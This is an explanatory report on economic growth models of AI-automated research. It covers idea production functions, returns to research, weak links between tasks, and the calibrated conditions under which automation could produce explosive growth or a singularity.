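# Economic growth models of AI-automated research and the conditions for a singularity

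## How growth models represent ideas, research and automation

Economic growth models are small systems of equations that relate what an economy produces to the people, machines and technical knowledge that go into it. Economists built most of them to explain steady growth like that of the United States, where income per person has risen by around 2 percent a year for the past 150 years (Charles Jones, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, 2021). More recently, some economists have used the same equations to work out what happens to growth if artificial intelligence (AI) takes over part or all of the work of research. Depending on a few parameters, growth may rise a little and settle at a new rate, or it may accelerate without end. In the most extreme case, output reaches infinity at a finite date, which economists call a singularity.

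### Why ideas drive growth

In this literature, an idea is a set of instructions for making or doing something, such as a drug formula, a chip design or the code of a spreadsheet program. Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, built his theory of growth on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once, a property economists call nonrivalry. One of his favourite examples, which Jones retells in *Paul Romer* (2019), is oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, sugar and salts that keeps children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Using the recipe to treat one child leaves it just as available for every other child in the world, while a nurse can look after only a limited number of children.

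Nonrivalry matters for production because of a simple argument about copying. A company that wants to make twice as many computers can build a second factory across the street and fill it with identical machines and equally skilled workers. It does not have to invent the computer again. So doubling the people and machines is enough to double output, and doubling the stock of ideas as well must more than double it. A standard equation with this property is

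Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology (the stock of ideas), K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. The capital exponent α is the weight of capital in producing goods, historically about one third. Doubling K and L doubles Y. Doubling A too makes Y four times as large.

Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. One more computer makes one worker more productive, so a growing population needs more computers just to keep productivity per worker the same. But the first spreadsheet program could make any number of workers more productive.

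### The idea production function

If ideas raise everyone's income, the next thing to explain is how fast they arrive. Growth models do this with an idea production function, which gives the growth rate of technology for a given research input R:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". For now R is simply the number of researchers.

The exponent λ measures parallel returns, or how much faster research progresses when more people work at the same time. When λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

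Treating λ as a constant assumes that a large enough research effort could push progress to any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, disputes this. Adding any number of today's engineers to a robot factory would not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to devise, install and test improvements in sequence. Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully be done at once, though better tools can raise it. He thinks this limit has seldom mattered so far because there were too few researchers to reach it. It could matter a good deal if machines multiplied the number of researchers.

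The exponent β measures diminishing returns to ideas. When β is above zero, each further percentage improvement takes more research than the one before. With λ = 1 and β = 2, for instance, an economy that has doubled its technology needs four times as many researchers to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Computer chips show the pattern. Their density grew by a steady 35 percent or so a year for decades, but by the end of that period, according to Jones, each doubling took 18 times the research effort it had taken in the early 1970s. (Many papers write φ for 1 − β, so their φ = 1 is β = 0.)

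Steady growth requires the two sides of this contest to balance. Suppose the research workforce grows at a constant percentage rate. Then R^λ rises at λ times that rate, while A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of technology. The product stays constant, and technology keeps growing at a constant rate, only if these two movements cancel:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. In the example above, r is one half, so a research workforce that grows by 4 percent a year sustains technology growth of 2 percent a year. If the workforce stops growing, technology still improves, but more and more slowly. With these numbers, each doubling takes four times as long as the last.

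These models are called semi-endogenous growth models. "Endogenous" means that research inside the model produces the growth, and "semi" means that research can sustain a steady growth rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. Fully endogenous models drop this requirement, typically by setting β to zero. A constant number of researchers then sustains constant growth, and a growing number should make growth speed up unless some other force holds it back. However, the number of researchers has risen enormously while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen.

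In the long run, growth in income per person depends on population growth, because a larger population supplies more researchers. Jones attributes only about 20 percent of American growth since 1950 to population, and the rest to more schooling, a better allocation of people and resources, and a rising share of people doing research. None of these can keep increasing forever, so recent history is a poor guide to the long run. The usual evidence about schooling suggests that better-educated researchers would not remove the dependence on population growth. If each year of education makes a person 5 percent more productive and everybody studies for twenty years, researchers' productivity rises by a fixed amount and then stops rising.

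### Why growth does not run away today

More ideas mean more output, which could in principle fund more research and so produce more ideas. This loop does not currently cause runaway growth because the main input to research is people, and higher output no longer produces more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call an input accumulable if investing output can increase its stock, which is true of machines but not of the human population today.

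Accumulating machines gives output only a limited boost. Suppose the capital stock grows in proportion to output, as it does when people save a constant share of their income. Substituting this into the production equation makes output proportional to A^(1/(1−α)) × L. With α at one third, the exponent on A is 1.5, so a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1.5 percent. The direct effect is 1 percent, and the other half a percent comes from the extra machines that a richer economy builds. Output then stops rising because each additional machine adds less when the number of workers is fixed.

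For most of human history, output did produce more people. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. It also assumes that the available technology limits how many people the land can feed, so population grows in step with technology. Together, these assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, which makes population grow faster than exponentially.

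Kremer tested this on estimates of world population going back to one million B.C. In 5000 B.C. the population was about 5 million and growing by 0.03 percent a year. By 1800 it was 900 million and growing by almost 0.6 percent a year. Kremer's model predicts that the growth rate rises in proportion to population. The growth rate did rise, but only about 17-fold, while population rose 180-fold. A version of the model in which ideas get harder to find fits these numbers more easily, because it has the growth rate rising less than proportionally with population. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with larger initial populations had faster technological change afterwards.

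The ancient figures are rough. Erdil and Besiroglu count this history in favour of semi-endogenous theory, but acknowledge reasonable debate over how well gradual acceleration fits the figures. Some economists regard institutions as the more fundamental cause of growth. The pattern has clearly ended. World population growth peaked at around 2 percent a year in the 1960s, then declined while population kept rising. Kremer's fuller model allows for this, because once incomes in the model are high enough, further increases slow population growth, and output no longer drives it.

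AI could restore the feedback loop in a different way. If machines can do research, R is no longer a count of people, and investment can increase it. Trammell and Korinek (2023) estimate in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The chips' total computing capacity had been doubling about every ten months for six years.

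### Tasks, automation and weak links

Machines seldom take over a whole occupation at once, let alone all of research, so Philippe Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, divide production into many tasks. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation that began at least 200 years ago. People perform each task until it is automated, and then capital performs it. The automated share, f, is the fraction of tasks that machines do. Research can be divided into tasks in the same way. Machines already sequence genomes and analyse data, while people still choose the questions.

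The effect of a given f depends on how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another, which the elasticity of substitution σ measures. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers use σ percent more of it relative to the other. Bicycle frames and wheels, an example from the 2020 version of Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, have a σ of zero. Cheaper frames don't lead buyers to use more frames per wheel, because a workshop with 200 wheels can make 100 bicycles whether it has 100 frames or a million.

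The wheels here are a weak link, meaning an essential task or input that improves slowly and so limits the total. Weak links can occur at any σ below 1, not only at zero. For two tasks with σ = 1/2, one form of the equation is Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂), where Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts done of each task. If both amounts are 2, output is 1. Raising the first amount tenfold lifts output to 1.82, and raising it a hundredfold lifts it to 1.98. Even an infinite amount of the first task brings output only to 2, the amount of the second. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the same point for any number of tasks: with infinite quantities of every task but one, total output equals the quantity of the remaining task.

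At σ = 1, there is no longer a ceiling on how much an increase in one task can raise output. A tenfold increase in one of two equally important tasks multiplies output by about 3.2, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by 10. The production equation with K^α describes this case, and in the task model α then reflects the share of tasks that machines perform. Above σ = 1, the economy can do without some tasks altogether.

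These models involve two kinds of substitution that are easy to confuse. Within an automated task, a machine replaces a person completely. Across tasks, σ may still be well below 1, so abundant machine work does not make up for scarce human work elsewhere. Automation still helps because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. If 100 workers are spread evenly over ten equal tasks and machines take over five, each remaining task gets 20 workers instead of 10. But the tasks that people still do come to limit total output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices (a laborious calculation) very quickly but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

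### Exponential growth, explosions and singularities

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. At 2 percent a year, output doubles every 35 years. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faster growth. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. For example, it could start at 2 percent and double every 20 years. In a Type II explosion, output grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at a finite date, which is called a singularity.

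A short calculation shows how an ordinary-looking equation can reach infinity. Let technology follow

dA/dt = A^1.5

where dA/dt is the increase in A per unit of time, and let A be 1 at time 0. The solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)². At t = 1 technology has reached 4, at t = 1.5 it is 16, and at t = 1.75 it is 64. Each quadrupling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit in before t = 2, where A becomes infinite.

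Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on the exponent. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. In the idea production function with a fixed research workforce, the exponent is 1 − β, which is less than 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. A singularity then requires a research input that grows with technology.

Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules out infinite output, just as it rules out exponential growth that never ends. The model has therefore broken down by the date t = 2. Such a model can describe a period of accelerating growth before something missing from its equations, such as a shortage of land or energy, starts to limit growth.

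Economists use "explosive growth" in two senses. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, call growth explosive when it is faster than exponential, whatever its current rate. Erdil and Besiroglu mean growth about ten times faster than is typical of today's advanced economies. Their threshold is a year in which world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest previous annual level, which excludes recoveries from a crash. From here on, this report uses the term in Erdil and Besiroglu's sense. An economy that grew by a constant 30 percent a year would double about every two years and eight months, so its growth would be explosive in this sense, but it would never reach a singularity.

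## What the theory proves about automated research

Aghion and colleagues apply their task model to research, focusing on the case where σ is below 1 and every research task is essential. If σ were above 1, research could continue without people, and ordinary accumulation of machines would lead to a singularity with no further automation. Growth has been roughly steady for a century, with no sign of such a singularity.

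### Automating part of research

Suppose machines are so plentiful that the automated tasks never hold up the rest. With L researchers (a constant share of the workforce, so L can stand for both), the research input is

R = L × (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −2. Automating half of the tasks multiplies R by 4, because each remaining task gets twice as many people and only half as many tasks limit the total. Automating 90 percent multiplies R by 100, because only a tenth of the tasks remain and each gets ten times as many people.

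These figures are ceilings, and a limited supply of machines can keep research well below them. If machines can do ten times as much work as the researchers, automating half of the tasks multiplies R by 3.6, which is close to the ceiling. But automating 90 percent multiplies it by only 11, because the same machines must cover many more tasks.

Even a large step of this kind leaves long-run growth unchanged. If λ = 1 and β = 3, and machines take over half of all research tasks at once, technology at first grows four times as fast. As it advances, further improvements get harder, and growth falls back to its original rate. Long-run growth is r times the growth rate of R, and after the step R again grows only as fast as the number of researchers. The level of technology, however, stays about 1.6 times as high as it would have been without the step (the cube root of 4). After the step to 90 percent,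 it stays 4.6 times as high.

If automation never stops, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, a fixed number of people concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, and R keeps growing. At 1 percent a year and σ = 0.5, this adds 2 percentage points to the growth rate of R. With λ = 1 and β = 3, it adds a third of that, about 0.67 points, to the growth rate of technology. This pace of automation is slow enough that machines, starting with none of the tasks, would take 69 years to reach half of them.

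The result depends on machines staying plentiful. In this example, their total capacity for research has to grow by more than 2 percent a year, even if the number of researchers is constant. In Aghion and colleagues' model, machines accumulate in line with output, which grows only as fast as technology when the workforce is constant. That growth is fast enough when β is below 1, but at β = 3 it is 0.67 percent a year, so the machines' capacity would grow too slowly and the extra growth would fade. For the extra 0.67 points of growth to last, each machine must also get better at research, as computer chips have done.

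*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds both requirements into a model of AI research with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips. Better AI can do a larger share of the tasks and gets more work out of each chip. A singularity requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double both the work done per chip and the ceiling on R in the formula above. If only the work per chip improves fast enough, the tasks still done by humans limit progress, and if only the automated share does, the same computing capacity is divided among more and more tasks, leaving less for each.

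When both conditions hold, the model reaches a singularity even though people always keep some tasks. Aghion and colleagues had concluded that a singularity seems to require automating everything when σ is below 1, but they took the pace of automation as given. In Tadepalli's model, progress speeds up automation. Tadepalli estimates from data on recent AI progress that doubling research effort produces 1.07 doublings of work per chip and 3.45 doublings of the ceiling. The first figure is so close to 1 that both conditions hold in only 49 percent of simulations that vary the inputs. The model also leaves out the computing power that AI companies need for training and experiments, which could be another weak link.

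### When machines do all the research

Full automation removes people from R altogether. Research then uses machines, and the stock of machines grows in line with output. Trammell and Korinek assume that producing goods still requires people, so that output is roughly proportional to A × L. Putting this in place of R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × (A × L)^λ = A^(λ−β) × L^λ

With a constant population, growth depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ is greater than β, better technology raises its own growth rate, and the model reaches a singularity. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows, even though human researchers don't limit it.

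A singularity requires the returns to research, r, to be above 1. The equation dA/dt = A^1.5 from the previous section is the case λ = 1 and β = 1/2. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−2). Doubling technology then doubles the number of machine researchers but makes each percentage improvement eight times as hard, so the growth rate falls to a quarter of its previous level.

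### When partial automation is enough

At σ = 1 the tasks that people keep no longer put a ceiling on the total, and a singularity can occur while people still do part of the work. Let ξ be capital's exponent in research. It rises with the share of research tasks that machines do, and reaches λ when they do all of them. The idea production function becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × K^ξ

The previous section showed that when people invest a constant share of output, capital ends up proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this for K gives

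growth rate of A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

so the condition for a singularity is

ξ/(1−α) > β

If β = 3 and ξ = 1, and automation raises α from its historical value of about a third to 0.4, the left side is 1.67, well short of 3, so there is no singularity. A singularity would require the capital exponent α to exceed two thirds. Aghion and colleagues give a more favourable example in which α, ξ and β all equal one half. The left side is then 1 and the right side 0.5, so the model reaches a singularity with only half of the tasks automated in each sector. The two examples differ mostly in β, whose value the theory cannot determine.

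The condition is correct, but the last step of its original proof is wrong. Jones marks the error in an annotated copy of the paper and credits Trammell with a correct proof. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, adds a shorter proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found in December 2025. With this proof, the condition can be read as a requirement on the strength of a feedback loop between technology and capital. A 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises the capital stock by 1/(1−α) percent, and a 1 percent increase in capital eventually raises technology by ξ/β percent. The product of these two numbers is the gain from one trip around the loop, and a singularity requires it to exceed 1.

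In the example with β = 3, the gain is 1.67 × 0.33 = 0.56. An outside improvement of 1 percent therefore leads to a further 0.56 percent, then 0.31 percent, and so on. These shrinking increments bring the total to 2.25 percent, more than double the original improvement, but no higher.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same kind of multiplication to AI companies. The paper finds almost no evidence on one of the factors, how strongly research effort responds to better AI. Given the paper's estimates of the other factors, Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

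### Research alone, production alone, or both

The September 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's review compares what happens when machines take over research, the production of goods, or both. Its main results for long-run growth are:

| What machines take over | Long-run growth in the model |
|---|---|
| Research only, r below 1 | Higher, but still in proportion to population growth |
| Research only, r above 1 | Singularity |
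| Production only, technology improving at a steady rate | Type I explosion |
| Production only, natural resources with a small fixed weight | Steady, at a much higher rate |
| Both | Singularity, unless returns to research are very low and natural resources matter |
| Both, natural resources a weak link | As for research only |

For research alone, Trammell and Korinek use Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' estimate of r = 1/3. While people do the research, technology grows at one third of the rate of population growth. Once machines do it, R grows at the same rate as output, which is the growth rate of technology plus that of population. The steady rate of technology growth is then r/(1−r), or one half, of the population growth rate. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, automating research raises technology growth from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

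This modest result describes only the distant future. Information-processing equipment takes less than 2 percent of American output, so an economy with automated research could at first devote far more machines to research. Technology would improve quickly for a while, and might produce machines that can do the remaining jobs too during that time.

Automating production raises growth by letting machines build more machines. In the simplest version, output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A can be read as the number of machines that one machine builds in a year. Suppose A is 0.5, people invest 40 percent of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. The capital stock then grows by 15 percent a year without any new ideas. If better technology also raises A by 2 percent a year, output growth starts at 17 percent and reaches 37 percent after 35 years. This accelerating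 growth is a Type I explosion. Trammell and Korinek show that a falling saving rate would not prevent it under standard assumptions about how people trade present against future consumption.

This is why automating production raises growth more reliably than automating research. Machines can build copies of themselves without new ideas, so β has no effect on that process. Automated research depends on finding new ideas, and unless r is high enough, the growing difficulty of finding them cancels out the growing number of machines.

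Production could also be automated without a sudden breakthrough. If a robot can do every job but costs too much today, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying, even if the robot never improves.

When both sectors are automated, the two effects reinforce each other. As production approaches full automation, α approaches 1 and the multiplier 1/(1−α) grows without limit. The condition for a singularity then holds for any β, as long as machines contribute something to research. Davidson and colleagues extend the condition to several sectors whose improvements feed into one another.

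### What could stop the feedback

Aghion and colleagues raise several objections to their own examples. AI may never manage every essential task, which would rule out the singularities that depend on full automation. Even with full automation, progress could slow if new ideas get harder to find. This may happen because researchers have to learn more before they can contribute, a problem that an AI able to absorb far more knowledge than a person might escape. But if it happens because the easiest discoveries come first, machines face the same dwindling supply as people.

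Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why r could nevertheless be higher for AI researchers than for people. Human research expands by adding separate brains that exchange information slowly, while AI research can also expand by building larger, well-connected systems, which might raise λ. AI may also be able to combine more existing ideas at once, which would lower β.

Another reason is that the average ability of researchers seems to have fallen as more people took up research, whereas a company can run many copies of its best model. Correcting for this decline, Ekerdt and Wu estimate r at about 3/5. Automating only research would then raise technology growth from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth. If α is 0.4 and all research is automated, the feedback loop would have a gain of 1, which is the border of a singularity.

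Returns also differ between fields. The efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the workforce improving them, which suggests an r of about 5. Estimates for AI software are above 1. But both fields may have benefited from discoveries made elsewhere, which would make their returns look higher than they are. AI research may also depend on data that only real economic activity generates. In that case, more virtual researchers would eventually need a larger economy to learn from.

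Physical tasks could hold back growth even if machines did all the thinking. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers became more than a hundred billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate. Over the same period, the laws of thermodynamics left power plants little room to improve. Their last example of a singularity therefore separates cognitive from physical work. In the model, a self-improving AI reaches infinite intelligence, but output becomes infinite only if physical tasks are inessential or if the AI also speeds up invention in physical work. If physical tasks are essential, a firm physical limit on improving them rules out infinite output.

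A task that cannot improve is less of an obstacle if machines can do it, because an economy can build a second power plant as efficient as the first. Building more of the same machines can then sustain exponential growth, and modest improvements in the slowest tasks are enough to make growth accelerate. A task that only people can do is a harder limit because the number of people does not grow with output. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes only after machines take over the last task that required people.

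Limits to parallel work could be just as restrictive. Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β from historical data much better than either number alone. Trammell and Korinek note that growth would also have stayed steady as the number of researchers rose if ideas were not getting harder to find but extra researchers added almost nothing. Technology growth would then have a maximum rate, and automating research would only bring the economy closer to it. Better tools might raise the maximum, but nobody knows by how much. If it stays fixed, even automating the whole economy would produce a Type I explosion but no singularity.

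Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives a similar limit from the time each round of improvement takes. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then the faster researchers double it again in one year, then in half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, producing a singularity. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because someone has to build and test the new chips. There is then no singularity, although speed still grows about 4,000-fold a year once doublings take a month. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time per round could shrink towards zero. This is a strong argument against a literal singularity, but it doesn't rule out growth fast enough to transform an economy.

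Natural resources are another input that investment cannot expand without limit. Trammell and Korinek put the resource share of income below 5 percent, with no clear upward trend. If the share stays at 5 percent, fully automating production raises the capital exponent from about 0.33 to 0.95. Technology growth of 1 percent a year would then support output growth of 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent today. If machines also do research, a singularity at β = 3 requires only that ξ exceed 0.15.

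These calculations set σ between resources and everything else to 1. If σ is lower, resources become a weak link, and output can eventually grow only as fast as research makes their use more efficient. With λ below β and a constant population, growth would then slow down despite full automation. The slowdown would begin only after resources' share of income had become much larger, so growth could accelerate for a long time first.

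The remaining objection is that faster automated research can reduce the reward for innovating. A firm pays for research because it expects to profit until a rival's better product replaces its own. Aghion and colleagues model an innovation that takes two steps, the first done by machines and the second by people. As the machines get faster, each new product becomes obsolete sooner, so funding the human step becomes less profitable. In the extreme case, firms stop funding it and growth falls to zero.

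They also give two replies. The first is that growth can explode again if AI can also do the second step. The second is that if speeding up the first step costs money, firms will stop paying for it once the second step is no longer profitable, so the economy never reaches the extreme case. The second reply fails if the machines' work becomes almost free. Trammell and Korinek add that many models of this kind already use capital as the only input to research and still have steady growth. Firms in these models don't innovate faster, even when they have the resources, because it would not be profitable.

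Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* examines a family of these models in which a larger population develops more products, leaving the research effort per product unchanged. Almost all of them imply that the economy could have grown hyperbolically all along by concentrating its research on fewer products. Firms do not do this because each wants its own patent or trade secret. Trammell finds such enormous waste implausible. But if these models are right, AI researchers that coordinated better than firms do could bring about extremely fast growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago.

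## What historical data imply: two calibrated models that disagree

Whether automated research leads to a singularity depends heavily on r, the returns to research. In 2020 Bloom, Jones and two colleagues estimated r for several fields by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Effort on computer chips rose 18-fold, or nearly 7 percent a year, while chip density grew about five times as fast, so r is about 5. In the American economy as a whole, effort has had to grow about three times as fast as productivity, which puts r at about 0.32.

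Davidson and colleagues use both values and add a third, an r of about 1 for AI software, meaning the algorithms that determine how much a given amount of computing power can do. This figure is the least certain of the three because AI companies have been expanding their research for only a few years and publish little about it, whereas the chip estimate rests on decades of data. Tadepalli collects other estimates, ranging from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Most have margins of error that include values above and below 1.

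Even the recent pace of progress is in dispute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes one estimate that the computing power needed for a given result falls 2.5-fold a year in the first stage of training large models, and another that it falls tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. If research input triples every year, as the paper assumes, the first estimate implies an r of 0.83 and the second an r of 2.1.

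### Four sectors that improve one another

Davidson and colleagues' condition for hyperbolic growth covers four sectors:

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α) > 1

Y stands for the production of goods, S for research on AI software, H for research on chips (hardware) and A for research on all other technology. Each f is the share of its sector's tasks that AI does.

The terms describe what happens when the economy's effective computing power (the number of chips times their quality times software efficiency) rises by 1 percent. If AI does a share f_S of software research, the extra computing power raises the input to that research by f_S percent, which eventually improves software by f_S r_S percent. Chips improve in the same way. Other technology improves by f_A r_A percent, and output then rises by more than that because a richer economy builds more machines. Output also rises by f_Y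 percent because AI does some of the production, and higher output pays for more chips. A singularity requires that these effects together raise computing power by more than another 1 percent.

With α at one third, the values of r give the following results:

| What AI automates | Sum of the four terms | Simulated time to a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | None: exactly at the threshold |
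| 20 percent of chip research, nothing else | 1.00 | None: any more would be enough |
| 15 percent of every sector | 1.12 | 16 years |
| 20 percent of every sector | 1.50 | 9 years |
| All software research, 5 percent of the rest | 1.32 | About 6 years |

Automating a little over 13 percent of every sector is enough to reach the threshold. Chips account for two thirds of that sum. If r for chips were 1 instead of 5, for example because chip makers had benefited from discoveries in other fields, the required share would be 29 percent.

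The six-year figure depends on two assumptions as well as the condition for a singularity. The simulated economy invests a very large share of its output, and research input for AI software is already growing by 110 percent a year at the start. AI companies have recently expanded at about that pace, but they cannot keep doubling their research staff every year for long. Both assumptions make the singularity come sooner in the model, but neither affects whether it occurs.

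The assumption that σ = 1 matters more, because it removes the ceiling derived in the previous section. At σ = 0.5, automating a fifth of the tasks can multiply research input by at most 1.56, so a small, fixed automated share gives a one-time gain and no singularity.

### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones made the general case for weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Jones and Tonetti try to measure the effect of weak links in American data. They begin with growth accounting, which subtracts the growth due to having more machines and workers from total growth. The remainder is growth in total factor productivity, which averaged 1.2 percent a year in private business between 1950 and 2023. They use the task model to divide this productivity growth into improvements in machines, improvements in people and everything else.

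This requires knowing how many tasks machines had taken over at each date, which standard economic statistics don't record. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks in each industry, then to estimate how much of each task machines were doing in each decade, an exercise they call a "heroic measurement". By these estimates, the automated share in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

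The next step depends on σ, which is set to 0.3. At this value, the concentration of people on fewer tasks should by itself raise labour productivity by about 2.4 percent a year. The actual rise was 2.3 percent, which leaves no growth to attribute to people getting better at the tasks themselves, apart from the effects of education, which the official data count separately. For example, a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

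Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The two thirds of tasks that people still did would have increasingly held back output. Capital's share of income, which actually reached 42 percent, would have fallen to nearly zero, so further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing to growth. By this calculation, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its post-1950 productivity growth.

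That number depends on uncertain assumptions. With σ = 0.1, the loss is 57 percent. If tasks were automated only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the advantage of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, removing most of the case for automation as the main source of growth. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the ChatGPT exercise many times, which would show how consistent the answers are but would not reveal a mistake that ChatGPT makes every time.

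The evidence that σ is below 1 is stronger. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of income going to computers has fallen from 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share would have risen as it became cheaper. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour also find values below 1. These estimates include cases where firms hand whole tasks to machines, so σ between tasks should be lower still.

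### Growth of 2.5 percent, or a singularity by 2060

In their projections, Jones and Tonetti let output fund research and let new ideas speed up automation. They set λ to 1 and β to 3, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy. In their first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at constant growth.

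In the second simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Output becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

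The slow simulation comes close to a singularity. Jones and Tonetti calculate the gain of the feedback loop for the case in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The gain is 0.95 with the private business figures, just below the threshold of 1 for a singularity, and 2.06 with the computer industry figures. With a gain of 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent a year, economic growth would eventually approach 19 percent a year, though very slowly. By their approximate formula, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would lift the private business gain to about 1.3.

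In the slow simulation, whether the last few tasks can ever be automated makes almost no difference for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if they can be, but falls to a low rate if people always keep 3 percent of the tasks. All these figures come from the version dated 29 March 2026, which carries a warning that the numbers may change.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a blog post about an earlier version, lists several things the model leaves out. In the model, every new idea improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to direct research at whatever is holding them back. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. And it holds λ and β constant, although AI might help scientists combine earlier work or choose better experiments.

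The point about directing research is serious, because directed research would speed up progress on the tasks that slow the simulated economy down. But high rewards do not guarantee success, and some weak links may have lasted because they are hard to fix. The post also proposes adding digital workers to the model. This would change less than it seems, since machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task. It would make a real difference only if digital workers multiplied or improved much faster than other machines. The post builds no alternative model, so it does not estimate how much any of these changes would matter.

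### The race between automation and weak links

The first difference between the two papers is their value of σ. To show why σ matters, Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines become infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that account for a third of the economy. Total output then rises by only 18 percent if σ = 0.3, but it more than triples if σ = 0.75 and becomes infinite if σ = 1.

Even so, Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite weak links if tasks are automated fast enough. The growth rate of the ceiling on research input equals the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks, divided by 1 − σ. Automation is fast enough if this ceiling rises faster than the research input that progress requires.

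Tadepalli applies this test to AI research, where input has recently more than doubled each year. At a σ of 0.61, the human share of tasks would have to shrink by about 28 percent a year. Tadepalli's estimates imply that better software alone is shrinking it by 69 percent a year. That would be enough even at Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, which requires 45 percent. Their historical rates of automation, 1.7 percent a year for private business and 4.2 percent for the computer industry, are far too slow. For AI research, the papers therefore disagree more because of the speed of automation than because of σ.

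The 69 percent figure is indirect, however. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of task, in human working hours, at which a model fails half the time. Since 2023 this limit has doubled about every four months, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth to better software. The calculation assumes that a model can do every task below the limit and none above it. Given the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling removes 60 percent of the work that people still have to do. But a model that fails at a task half the time cannot simply take it over. Research may also include much work that doesn't resemble the test tasks, such as deciding which problems deserve attention.

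If the estimate is roughly right, the main obstacle is how quickly AI gets more work out of each chip, rather than human tasks. That rate is the tighter limit in 80 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Uncertainty about it accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty over whether a singularity occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. So the answer again depends on the pace of software progress, which AI companies could measure much better than outsiders can.

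*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how strong the loop is now. It measures AI capabilities on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Raising the index by one point requires algorithms that are about 15 percent more efficient, which is why the threshold in the previous section is 15 percent when r is 1. Based on engineers' reports, the paper roughly estimates that each point has raised research productivity by 9 percent since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold, but the effect has been growing.

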